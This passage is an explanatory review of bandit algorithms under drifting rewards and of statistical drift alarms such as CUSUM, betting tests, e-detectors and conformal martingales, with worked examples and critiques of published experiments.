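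In the most striking test, the elimination method dropped arm 1 after two weeks, but Thompson sampling was showing arm 1 to nearly all its visitors by the end. In the daily data, Thompson sampling showed arm 1 to almost nobody between days 22 and 25. All the arms performed worse on those days, which lowered the estimates of the arms it was showing but left arm 1's estimate unchanged. Arm 1 then looked better by comparison, so it began to receive more visitors. From day 26 to day 30, all the arms performed better, and arm 1's estimate rose most because arm 1 was getting the most traffic.

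The elimination method had stopped showing arm 1 long before, so its half of the traffic has no direct measurement of arm 1 after day 30. But by then, nearly everyone in the Thompson sampling half saw arm 1, while the elimination half saw arms 2, 3 and 4 in equal shares. Towards the end, the elimination half earned more per visitor, so arm 1 was probably worse than the average of the other three. The researchers describe arm 1 as clearly the worst, but this comparison alone doesn't prove that it was worse than each of the others.

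Without the other half, the operators might well have counted this test as a success. Rewards rose just as the algorithm settled on arm 1, and that arm looked better in the algorithm's own data. Fiez and colleagues warn that such failures often go unnoticed because companies lack a suitable comparison. A comparison group that receives a fixed random split can reveal the failure even when the algorithm's own records look fine.

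### How much the Amazon tests show

The other published tests had less dramatic results. In the second test, Thompson sampling gave most of its traffic to arm 2 for much of the run, although arm 2 had the lowest estimated cumulative gain in the half that used the elimination method. The two halves earned almost the same. The estimated differences between arms were too small for the elimination method to drop any of them, so arm 2's last place may have been chance. More worryingly, midway through the run, arm 2 would have appeared significantly better than the others in an ordinary significance test on Thompson sampling's data.

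In another test, where rewards drifted only mildly, Thompson sampling earned 2.45% more than the elimination method. But the data it collected did not support a decision about any arm, while the elimination method ruled out two arms early. Fiez and colleagues see the lost reward as a tradeoff for reaching conclusions sooner, which would let a company run more tests. They don't report whether the extra tests would make up for the lost reward.

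An offline experiment shows the same trade-off under more controlled conditions. The researchers took daily success rates from a variation on a past test, in which one arm was best every day, and ran each algorithm 100 times with 10,000 visitors a day. Thompson sampling lost the least reward, but it rarely identified the best arm with statistical significance because it gave the other arms too few visitors. The elimination method lost nearly as little and identified the best arm fastest. Splitting visitors equally among all arms lost the most reward.

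The live tests are good evidence that Thompson sampling sometimes fails seriously on real traffic, but they do not show how often. Fiez and colleagues ran dozens of tests and published only a handful, which they chose because they found them particularly interesting. They say that these capture the general outcomes and that algorithms designed for stationary rewards fail regularly, but they give no count. They also designed the method that performed best.

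### When elimination is safe

The elimination method has its own weakness, because it can never bring back an arm it has dropped. Its guarantee requires the same arm to lead in cumulative gain at the end of every day of the test. If so, the method keeps that arm with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate the operators choose, normally 10%. The method is guaranteed to eventually drop all the other arms only if the best arm's average lead also stays above some positive level from some day onwards.

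The assumption allows the best arm to perform worse than others on some days, as long as its earlier lead makes up for them, but it rules out an arm that starts behind and overtakes the leader later. In Garivier and Moulines's first simulation, arm 1 leads arm 3 by 300 in cumulative gain at round 3,000, and arm 3 takes the lead at about round 3,750. If the elimination method had dropped arm 3 before its reward rose, it would have missed all 2,000 rounds in which arm 3 was by far the best.

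Fiez and colleagues defend the assumption with data from several marketing experiments that split traffic evenly. Every message's success rate varied considerably from day to day, with no consistent pattern to its trends and cycles, but the differences between messages were much steadier. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a test lasting a few weeks, where the messages share most of their drift. In a system that runs for years, one option is more likely to overtake another, so permanently dropping an option is harder to justify.

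### Accounting for when visitors arrived

Another way to protect an adaptive test is to model the source of the drift. Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, observe that a randomised trial with a fixed split needs no such model, because every treatment faces the same mix of days and users. Each treatment's average is therefore a fair estimate of how it would have performed if everyone had received it. Adaptive algorithms lose this protection when they change the split.

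Their remedy, deconfounded Thompson sampling, takes into account the context of each observation, such as the day of the week or the user's country. The algorithm learns how each arm performs in each context, then averages the results, weighting each context by how common it is in the population. It plays each arm with the probability that the arm is best for the whole population, regardless of the current visitor's context.

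Suppose message A gets more clicks than message B from Monday to Friday, but B does so well at weekends that it gets more over the full week. Standard Thompson sampling could send nearly all its traffic to A by Friday and then collect little data on B at the weekend. The deconfounded version remains uncertain about B until it has weekend data, because it accounts for the two days not yet observed.

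Qin and Russo simulated a week-long test with 100 users a day and rewards that depended on the day. At the end of the week, the algorithm had to choose one arm for future use. Deconfounded Thompson sampling and a fixed equal split both chose nearly optimal arms, but deconfounded Thompson sampling lost less reward during the test. Standard Thompson sampling did not gather the information it needed to choose well. Neither did a version of UCB with the same correction for context as deconfounded Thompson sampling, so modelling the drift is not enough if the algorithm explores badly.

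Their theorem limits the expected regret per round to the order of √(K / precision) for K arms, ignoring logarithms. Precision measures how accurately an arm's average performance over the population could be estimated if the system had played that arm in every round so far. In a stationary problem, precision grows with every visitor. When days differ, data from a million visitors on Monday may provide little information about how an arm performs on Sunday, so the guarantee can stay weak until the important contexts have occurred.

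The method depends on a correct model of the drift. Qin and Russo assume that the contexts explain all of the drift, and that the analyst can express beliefs about how performance in different contexts is related. Fiez and colleagues object that such a model is hard to specify in advance, because the trends and cycles in their marketing data differed between experiments and even within the same one. A competitor's price cut, for example, is harder to anticipate than a day-of-week effect. Weighting by assignment probability requires no such model, but its estimates are noisier.

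### A benchmark from retail experiments

The Amazon tests don't show how often adaptive methods do worse than an equal split. A benchmark built from past experiments at ASOS, an online fashion retailer, gives a partial answer. In *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation*, Che, Jiang and colleagues (2024) derived 241 test problems from 78 real experiments in which treatment effects varied considerably from day to day. They simulated 750 adaptive experiments on each problem. The main results are for experiments with ten batches of 100 users, where the algorithm could change the split only between batches.

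The researchers judged each method by the arm it chose at the end. Top-two Thompson sampling, a variant designed to find the best arm, beat an equal split on 51.8% of the problems. When methods based on Thompson sampling did worse than an equal split, the average shortfall was 10.7%. The researchers explain that adaptive algorithms often overfit to early-batch performance that does not last.

Their own method did better. After each batch, it simulates the rest of the experiment and plans the split that should give the best result. It beat an equal split on 60.5% of the problems and fell short by an average of 6.9% on the others.

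If the 241 problems were independent, a method no better than an equal split would win on about half of them, give or take three percentage points. The 51.8% is well within that range, while 60.5% is clearly above it. But many of the problems come from the same experiments and probably resemble each other, so the 60.5% result is less certain than it looks. The same researchers designed the winning method and the benchmark, and they assume drift is predictable, as with weekday effects.

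*AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a software package by the same four researchers, tested adaptive methods on the ASOS data with much larger batches. Even with 100,000 users per batch, all the adaptive methods tested were worse than an equal split at identifying the best arm. A Thompson sampling method that accounts for context also did worse than an equal split with batches of 10,000 users, but it did far better than an equal split when it could update after every user.

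That contrast suggests that infrequent updates cause part of the failure. If a system changes its split once a day, one unusual day can determine what it shows throughout the next day. Fiez and colleagues make a similar point about live systems. Most update daily or weekly, so the first few days of a short test can have too much influence on the rest.

Unlike the Amazon tests, the ASOS benchmark provides a success rate, but only for simulated users at one retailer. It scores the final choice of arm, not the reward earned during the test, which ordinary Thompson sampling tries to maximise. A company that wants to earn clicks during a test could still prefer an algorithm that scores poorly on this benchmark, but it would need a comparison group on its own traffic to find out whether that algorithm earns more.

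## How a drift alarm works and what it can guarantee

A drift alarm checks a system's data as they arrive and alerts the operators when there is enough evidence of a change. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection. Statisticians can prove limits on false alarms, but the meaning of these limits depends on the method, and each method is designed to detect a particular kind of change.

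### What a monitor can look for

Suppose the website from the earlier examples shows message A to every visitor, and its operators will accept a drop in the click rate of up to 0.1. The table shows three possible changes.

| Change | Have the inputs changed? | Has the loss crossed the tolerance? | Is A now the wrong choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More visitors use phones, but click rates stay the same | Yes | No | No |
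| A's click rate falls from 0.5 to 0.35 | No | Yes | No |
| B's click rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7 | No | No | Yes |

A monitor that tracks only the inputs doesn't need labels (the true outcomes or correct answers). But inputs change all the time, and many of the changes are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should respond only to harmful shifts, which push the error or loss above a stated tolerance. It can be hard to guess which shifts are harmful. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered pictures of handwritten digits in several ways, moving the digits within the picture reduced a classifier's accuracy the most, although it would hardly affect a person's ability to read them.

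Watching the loss can also mislead. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) point out in *Deciding When to Decide* that a decision can remain the best one available while its loss rises, and that a better option can appear while the loss stays the same. The last row of the table, where a neglected arm improves, shows the second case.

### Why repeated tests produce false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level, run once at a sample size fixed in advance, gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. An operator who runs a new test on each week's data has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift (1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93).

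Retesting all the data collected so far is less wasteful, and successive tests mostly agree because they share most of their data. But the chance of a false alarm still grows with every check, and an operator who never stops checking will eventually get one. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a stream of zeros and ones whose true mean never changed. They rechecked an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate as the sample grew from 20 to 1,000. The share of runs in which the bound had failed at least once soon passed 10%.

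The standard fix is to divide the permitted 5% among all the checks. One scheme gives the i-th check a share proportional to 1/i², so that the total is 5% even over an endless series. The hundredth check then has an allowance of about 0.0003%, and the data must deviate by about 4.5 standard errors to set off the alarm, compared with 1.6 for a single one-sided test. A scheme that halves the allowance at every check is even worse, because the required number of standard errors grows as fast as the standard error shrinks. Extra data therefore never make the test more sensitive. Both schemes are less sensitive than they could be because they ignore the overlap between successive tests.

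### CUSUM

Engineers have used an alarm designed for continuous checking since 1954, when E. S. Page published CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write its statistic after case n as

M(n) = L(n) · max( M(n−1), 1 ), starting from M(0) = 0.

L(n) is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the latest outcome if the suspected change has happened divided by its probability if it has not. The alarm sounds when M(n) reaches a threshold. Taking logarithms turns the product into the running sum that gives the method its name.

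Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10%, and its operators want to know if the rate rises to 20%. An error is twice as likely after the change (0.2/0.1), so each error doubles the statistic. A correct answer is slightly less likely (0.8/0.9), so each one multiplies the statistic by 0.889. With a threshold of 20, five errors in a row always set off the alarm, because the statistic is at least 1 before each update and five doublings raise it to at least 32.

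The "max" in the formula makes CUSUM quick because the statistic never has to climb back from below 1, however long the model has worked well. CUSUM therefore reacts to a change after a million cases about as fast as to one after a hundred. The average run length is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. Shin and colleagues cite a classical result that, if the distributions before and after the change are both known, no other procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

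A CUSUM left running will still give a false alarm eventually, because even at an error rate of 10%, five errors in a row will occur sooner or later.

### A betting test, step by step

A betting test can use the same multipliers as CUSUM, but it never resets. It therefore caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stronger guarantee than CUSUM's.

1. The operators choose a tolerated error rate, here 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1.
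2. Before each case, the gambler bets that the model will make an error, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were exactly 10%.
3. Each error doubles the stake, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.889. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. At any lower rate the gambler loses on average.
4. The alarm sounds if the stake reaches 20.

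Ville's inequality, published in 1939, caps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, however often the operators look and however long the monitor runs. When the error rate is at or below 10%, the bets offer no profit on average. If the stake still had a greater than 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped at 20 would hold more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, and so would profit from those bets. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%.

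If the true error rate is 20%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.2 × log 2 + 0.8 × log 0.889, or 0.0444, per case. For the stake to reach 20, its logarithm must grow by log 20, or 3.0, which takes about 67 labelled cases.

These multipliers are the likelihood ratio for a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the alternative is known, betting with the likelihood ratio makes the logarithm of the stake grow faster on average than any other valid bet. But operators seldom know how far the error rate will rise. With this bet, the stake tends to shrink unless the error rate exceeds about 14.5%, so a rise to 12% would usually go unnoticed.

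### Bets that adapt to the data

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, let the size of the bet vary. If ε is the tolerated loss and z(i) is the loss on case i, between 0 and 1, the stake after t cases is

stake(t) = product over i of [ 1 + λ(i) · ( z(i) − ε ) ].

The betting rate λ(i) may depend on earlier cases but not on case i itself. The example above uses a constant λ of 1.11, while their rule sets λ from the average and variance of past losses, and sets it to zero while that average is at or below the tolerance. At an error rate of 20%, once these estimates had settled, the stake would take about 82 cases to grow 20-fold, compared with 67 under the ideal bet. At 12%, it would take about 1,460 cases, but the stake would at least grow.

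If the expected loss, given everything that has happened so far, is at most ε in every round, then the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This guarantee requires a bounded loss and the true label after each decision. The data need not be independent, and the environment may drift in any way.

An alarm is therefore evidence that the expected loss exceeded the tolerance at some point, but the loss may have fallen back within it since. The cap on the probability of a false alarm also applies to each monitored setting separately. An operator who monitors 50 possible settings of a model, each with a cap of 5%, could get up to 2.5 false alarms on average even if every setting stays within the tolerance. Timans and colleagues warn that an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting still looks safe has no guarantee without a further correction.

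A bet based on an estimated likelihood ratio may not be exactly fair. *E-valuator* estimates this ratio from past runs of AI agents that take several actions to complete a task, with a separate model scoring each action. To account for errors in the estimate, it sets the alarm threshold using a second group of runs that ended in a correct answer, based on the highest value the statistic reached in each. With a chosen confidence, say 95%, the threshold flags at most a chosen share of successful runs, say 5%, at any step. Those values require at least 59 successful runs for calibration. The guarantee also requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so a change in what users ask for could invalidate the threshold.

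### When the change comes late

The betting test's lifetime cap makes it slow to react to late changes. Suppose the model from the example works normally for 1,000 cases, with 100 errors and 900 correct answers. The stake is then 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.889⁹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶. If the error rate then rises to 20%, the gambler needs about 830 cases to get back to a stake of 1, and the usual 67 more to reach 20. Over those roughly 900 cases, the model makes about 90 more errors than the operators agreed to tolerate.

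A more accurate model makes the delay longer. If the error rate in the first 1,000 cases had been 5% instead of 10%, getting back to 1 would have taken about 1,740 cases. In Timans and colleagues' analysis, the worst-case delay likewise contains a term proportional to the time of the change.

Their adaptive rule avoids much of this loss because it stops betting while the model does well. But if it calculates the model's average loss from the whole record, it is slow to start betting again when the model gets worse. If the loss averages 5% over 1,000 cases and then rises to 20%, the overall average takes another 500 cases to reach 10%, and the gambler bets nothing until then. The delay comes from averaging over old and new conditions, which also makes UCB slow to respond to a falling click rate.

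Timans and colleagues shorten the delay with a sliding window, but caution that it makes the monitor more sensitive to misleading data. The cap still holds if the window affects only the betting rate, because that rate depends only on past data. If the window also removes old losses from the stake, the gambler gets back money the bets had lost, and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

### New money every round: e-detectors

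E-detectors give the gambler new money openly and accept a weaker guarantee in return. Shin and colleagues start a new betting test at every case, each with its own stake of 1, and combine them. Taking the largest current stake gives a version of CUSUM. Adding the stakes gives a version of another classical method, Shiryaev–Roberts, whose total follows the rule

M(n) = L(n) · ( M(n−1) + 1 ).

One of these gamblers starts immediately after the change, whenever it comes, and has lost nothing beforehand.

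An alarm threshold of 1/α guarantees an average run length (the average number of cases before a false alarm) of at least 1/α. By case n, the gamblers have received n units of money in total. If the bets are fair or worse, they can't on average hold more than they have received. They hold at least 1/α units when the alarm sounds, so on average at least 1/α cases must have passed by then.

A threshold of 20 therefore caps the lifetime probability of a false alarm at 5% for the single bet, but for an e-detector it guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 cases apart on average. In the example, that bound is close to the actual average for the Shiryaev–Roberts version. Its total at the alarm is always between 20 and 42, so its average run length must also be between 20 and 42 cases.

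Operators who want an average run length of 10,000 cases need a threshold of 10,000. After a rise to 20%, a gambler who starts at the change reaches that threshold in about 207 cases, whether the change comes early or late. CUSUM's statistic is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts total, so its true run length can be much longer than the guarantee, and a lower threshold may be enough. But finding that lower threshold requires good knowledge of the data before the change. When operators lack that knowledge, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, which never alarms later than CUSUM at the same threshold.

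These guarantees do not require the data to follow a known family of distributions. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of betting methods, describes e-detectors as the first procedures with a proven average run length for many problems of this kind. However, a long average run length does not rule out early false alarms. A detector that gave a false alarm on the first case half the time, and after 20,000 cases the other half, would also have an average run length of about 10,000.

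### One stake divided among many starts

A monitor can restart and still keep the lifetime cap if all the restarts share a single stake, an option Shin and colleagues mention in a remark. If the gamblers' starting stakes add up to no more than 1, the gamblers can be treated as one gambler with a stake of 1, so Ville's inequality applies to their total. But the later gamblers must start with very little.

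Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the stake so that the gambler who starts at case s receives

log 2 · [ 1/log(s+1) − 1/log(s+2) ].

The gambler who starts at case 1 gets 37% of the stake. The one who starts at case 1,001 gets about 1/69,000 of it and must multiply that by about 1.4 million to bring the total to 20. Because the gambler's money grows exponentially, this takes only about 320 cases at an error rate of 20%.

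| Method and guarantee when nothing changes | Delay if the change comes at once | After 1,000 cases | After 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bet: at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 67 | about 890 | about 826,000 |
| Shared stake: at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 90 | about 320 | about 510 |
| E-detector: average run length of at least 10,000 | 207 | 207 | 207 |

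Each delay is the number of labelled cases needed to raise the alarm at average growth, using the example's multipliers. For the two methods with restarts, the calculation includes only the gambler who starts right after the change. Others who start at nearly the same time add to the total, so the alarm comes slightly earlier.

The e-detector's delay stays constant, but it keeps raising false alarms. Over a million cases without drift, with a restart after each alarm, the Shiryaev–Roberts version would raise between 50 and 100. That may be acceptable if an alarm means that an engineer spends ten minutes checking a chart. If an alarm takes a system out of service, the operators will probably prefer the lifetime cap on the probability of a false alarm. However, that cap covers only the period up to the first alarm, and each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm of up to 5%.

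No detector can keep to a lifetime cap on false alarms and also have a delay that stays constant however late the change comes. Liu and colleagues prove that under a cap of α, any detector's average delay for some change between times t and 2t is at least of order log(t/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if the detector knows the distributions before and after the change. The delay grows because a finite allowance for false alarms must cover an endless range of possible change times, which leaves very little for most late periods. In the example, the lower bound at t = 1,000 is about 220 cases, ignoring constants.

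### Watching the inputs with conformal martingales

Liu and colleagues' method monitors inputs, so it doesn't need labels. It is a type of conformal test martingale, a monitor that bets on ranks. A fixed formula turns each input into a score, such as how uncertain a classifier is about a picture. The monitor then calculates the new score's rank, which here means the share of earlier scores that are no higher. If nothing has changed, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average one half, so a gambler who bets that they will be higher or lower should expect no profit.

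In the standard version, each new score joins the pool used for later comparisons. After a change, the pool fills with scores from the new conditions, and those scores start to look normal. To avoid this, Shaer and colleagues introduced conditional conformal martingales in 2026, which compare every new score with the same reference data. But the reference data are only a sample. If their scores happen to be slightly low, new scores will rank slightly high forever, and a gambler betting on this could get rich even though nothing had changed.

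Their solution is to tax every bet. With a rank p and a bet η between −1 and 1, where a positive bet is on high ranks, the stake is multiplied by

1 + κ · [ η · ( p − 1/2 ) − |η| · w ].

Here w limits the error in the reference ranks, and κ is a scaling constant that keeps the multiplier between 0 and 2. A standard choice for w is √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ), where n is the number of reference scores and δ is the allowed probability that the error exceeds w. With 1,000 scores and δ = 5%, w is 0.043. The average rank must move by more than w before any constant bet can gain on average. If scores follow a bell curve, such a bet cannot detect a shift of less than about 0.15 standard deviations, however long the monitor runs. It also cannot detect a change that makes scores more variable but leaves the average rank at one half.

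If the limit holds for the reference data, the probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most α. Including the chance δ that the limit does not hold raises this bound to α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% when α and δ are both 5%.

Each gambler must also decide which way to bet and how much. Liu and colleagues treat this as an investment problem with three assets: cash, a bet on high ranks and a bet on low ranks. Each gambler averages over all fixed divisions of money among the three, giving more weight to those that would have earned more so far. After 100 rounds, this strategy earns at least 1/201 of what the best fixed division would have earned. Operators have no betting parameters to tune.

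In simulations where the scores shifted by one standard deviation, the earlier conditional method took a median of 24 rounds to detect an immediate change, but 216 rounds to detect one that came after 4,000 uneventful rounds. The restarting method's delay grew by only two to four rounds each time the uneventful period became 2.7 times longer. In a test with 1,000 reference pictures, where photographs became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 rounds for the restarting method and 245 for the conditional method. The theory behind these delays assumes that the new distribution stays fixed after the change, although the experiments also included gradual drift.

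*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) removes the need for an allowance for unlucky reference data by calculating exactly how likely each rank is, given the ranks so far. For instance, nine reference scores leave ten gaps where a new score can fall, and the first new score is equally likely to land in any of them. If it lands above all nine, the chance that the next one does too rises to 2/11, because the first has made it more plausible that the top gap is wide. Bets at these odds are exactly fair, so the false-alarm guarantee holds without the allowance.

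Drift is harder to detect without reference data. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) considers streams whose normal distribution is unknown. Conditions present from the start of such a stream count as normal, even if they would have counted as a change had they arrived later. A detector with a lifetime cap therefore has some chance of never reacting to a change, which makes its average delay infinite. For such detectors, the paper instead bounds the delay with high probability.

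### When labels are late or scarce

A monitor normally needs labels to detect whether a shift is harmful. These may arrive long after the decision, as when a lender learns a year later whether a borrower has repaid. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that accepts labels in delayed batches. Its false-alarm guarantee still holds when labels are late, but the delay in learning of the harm is at least as long as the delay in receiving the labels.

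The test compares two bounds. One is an upper bound on the model's expected loss before deployment, calculated from labelled data held back from training. The other is a lower bound on the expected loss since deployment, which stays valid however often the operators check it. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If the model's average expected loss since deployment never exceeds its original loss by more than the tolerance, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most δ. This version requires the losses to be bounded and independent, but their distribution may drift.

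The average error rate since deployment can stay within the limit long after the current rate has passed it. Suppose the error rate was 10% before deployment and the operators tolerate a rise of five percentage points. If the rate stays at 10% for 1,000 cases and then rises to 20%, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%, and any alarm before then would count as false. The test of Timans and colleagues applies to the expected loss in each round, so the model is in violation as soon as its current rate passes the limit.

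Labels can also be expensive. If experts check only one case in 100, collecting the 67 labelled cases of the betting example takes 6,700 cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch the labels further with the help of a second model, which guesses the missing ones. In each round, the estimated loss is

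estimate = η · (average loss on unlabelled cases, by guessed labels) + (average true loss on labelled cases) − η · (average loss on the same labelled cases, by guessed labels).

The number η controls how much the estimate relies on guessed labels. Suppose η is 1 and the monitored model has an error rate of 14% on 1,000 unlabelled cases when judged by guessed labels. Experts label another 50 cases and find an error rate of 20%, whereas guessed labels for the same cases would have given 16%. The guessed rate is four percentage points too low on those cases, so the corrected estimate is 14% + 4%, or 18%.

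The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the guesses are poor, and good guesses also make it more precise. If the guessed and true labels lead to different verdicts on four of the 50 cases, the standard error is about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 5.7 from the 50 labels alone. Getting the same precision without the guesses would take nearly twice as many expert labels. Poor guesses can make the estimate less precise, so Zhang and colleagues adjust η as the data come in, using only earlier rounds.

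They prove the same kind of guarantee as Podkopaev and Ramdas, a cap on the probability of ever giving a false alarm. The guarantee holds for any drift between rounds and any quality of guesses. They call it assumption-free, but every round must include at least one true label, the loss must be bounded, and the labelled and unlabelled cases within a round must be independent draws from the same distribution. That last condition is easy to break. For example, if experts mostly label the cases that customers complain about, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The method also monitors the average loss since deployment, so it can be just as slow to register a recent rise.

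### Is the decision still the right one?

Zheng and colleagues test directly whether a deployed decision has become suboptimal. Their method, RADAR, is for plans that an organisation optimised once and is reluctant to change, such as the division of a city into police zones. It assumes that the analyst knows which goals the plan was meant to balance but may not know how much weight each goal had.

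1. RADAR looks for weights under which the existing plan would have been the best choice on the old data.
2. It splits the new data at random into two parts and uses one part to find the best plan for current conditions with the same weights.
3. It uses the other part to estimate how much worse the existing plan performs than the new one. If the same data had also been used to pick the new plan, that plan would look better than it is.
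4. It rejects the existing plan if the estimated gap exceeds the tolerance by about 1.6 standard errors, for a test at the 5% level.

The guarantee is weaker than those of the betting tests. For a single test, the false-alarm probability is at most 5% in the limit of large samples. For this to hold, the old plan must contain enough information about the weights, the old data must be enough to estimate them accurately, and the performance measure must be suitably smooth. If several sets of weights explain the old plan equally well but give different answers about whether it is still adequate, more new data can't show which answer is right.

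RADAR can also run repeatedly on a window of recent data, but the RADAR paper leaves an explicit correction for repeated testing to future work. Without that correction, the 5% should not be read as a cap on the chance of a false alarm over the system's lifetime.

An experiment on dividing shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories shows why it matters what a drift alarm tests for. One change in demand made a different division best but hardly affected the loss of the existing one. At the strongest level shown, RADAR detected this change in 68% of 50 trials, while a monitor based on loss detected it in 4%. A general test for changed inputs detected it in 66%, but that test also raised an alarm in every trial where the product pictures changed and the demand for each group did not.

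Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the police zones that Atlanta used from December 2011 to March 2019. A test for changes in the inputs was above its threshold at every check, so it could not have helped the police decide when to redraw the zones. RADAR first rejected the plan in June 2016 and kept rejecting it afterwards. The plan that replaced it in 2019 reduced workload imbalance by 43%. This confirms that a better plan existed by 2019, but not that June 2016 was the right time to switch. The evidence also comes from a single case, analysed in hindsight.

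RADAR can compare plans because the analyst can calculate from the recorded incidents how any plan would have performed. Operators of a bandit algorithm usually lack such data for the arms it rarely plays.

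## How alarms perform in tests and on systems that choose their own data

The guarantees in the previous section limit false alarms only under stated assumptions, and many commonly used detectors have no such limit when operators run them every day. Someone has to measure how often those detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed.

### Thirty days without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated a month of monitoring with the Adult Income data, a public table of about 30,000 people with 14 features such as age and occupation. Each day, a detector compared a batch of 50 to 500 records with a fixed reference set. All the batches came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh counted how many of the 30 days had an alarm and averaged the counts over five repetitions. In separate runs, Singh raised the recorded ages gradually over ten days, by up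 to 20 years, to test whether the detectors would detect a real change.

The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts each feature into ten bins and measures how much the share of records in each bin has changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of a feature. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) tests compare all the features at once. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds too often.

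| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, 50 records a day | 100 records | 200 records | 500 records | Drift days with an alarm, ages up by 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 0 | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 46% |

The PSI result is plausible because simple arithmetic predicts much of it. With ten equal bins and 50 records, PSI averages about 0.18 by chance, and a feature crosses the usual alarm threshold of 0.2 about a third of the time. If any one of 14 features can raise an alarm, there will be one almost every day. At 100 records, the same approximation predicts an alarm only about one day in five, far fewer than Singh counted. Rare categories and empty bins, which inflate PSI, may explain the gap.

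A false-alarm count means little by itself. MMD raised almost no alarms on days without drift, but it also raised none when everyone's recorded age increased by 20 years.

The low counts for the three statistical tests are harder to trust. At a 5% threshold, each test should give about 75 false alarms in the 1,500 quiet days that Singh simulated across all batch sizes. KS gave 11, MMD 9 and LSDD 17, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its tables also list identical false alarm counts with and without a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold to allow for the number of features, although the paper claims the correction greatly reduced them. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these rates.

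The simulation's quiet days differ only by sampling noise, while real inputs also vary with weekdays, holidays and advertising campaigns. A deployed detector would probably raise more alarms, many of them about real but harmless changes. Larger batches fix PSI's noise problem but make alarms about harmless changes more common. With 100,000 records on each side, a KS test at the 5% level detects a gap of about 0.6 percentage points between the two distributions, which may make no difference to the model's accuracy. Singh didn't measure accuracy, so even the "correct" detections in the table show only that the ages had changed.

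### Monitors that learn what to look for

Text and images have no obvious list of features to compare. If an operator chooses a measure of change in advance, a narrow one may miss an unexpected change and a broad one reacts slowly. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that revises its measure as the data arrive.

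The monitor is an e-detector, which adds new capital to a betting test at every observation. At each step it picks a possible change point, trains a classifier to tell items before that point from items after it, and bets that the next item will look like the later group. The classifier is trained before the next item arrives, so that item can't influence it. To keep the bet nearly fair, the monitor subtracts the classifier's average score on a calibration set of normal items.

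Because that average is only an estimate, the guaranteed average time to a false alarm becomes exact only as the calibration set grows large. In simulations, 30 calibration items were enough, but with 10, false alarms came too soon when the target was 10,000 observations.

The researchers compared adaptive monitors with fixed ones that had the same target for false alarms. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest monitor used a language model to generate yes/no questions about the reviews, which soon included one about ambiance. It detected the change much sooner than a fixed monitor set to track ambiance from the start. The researchers think the fixed monitor was slower because it is hard to write a description of a change that matches the numerical representation of the text.

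On photographs of birds, an ensemble of two adaptive monitors was the fastest, followed by the monitor with yes/no questions. The adaptive monitors' advantage over fixed ones was less consistent here. When yellow bills became more common, a fixed monitor that checked for yellow bills did about as well as the other adaptive monitors.

The third dataset came from an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated the scribe's model on a known date in February 2026. The dataset contained 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after, and the monitors tracked the differences between each draft and the version the clinician signed. All the adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. The ensemble and a monitor that worked directly on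 numerical summaries of the text were the quickest this time, probably because the update had changed the structure of whole notes. The language model's questions detected the change more slowly but gave the hospital's operations team more information. In one stream, the share of edits that removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91% to 68%.

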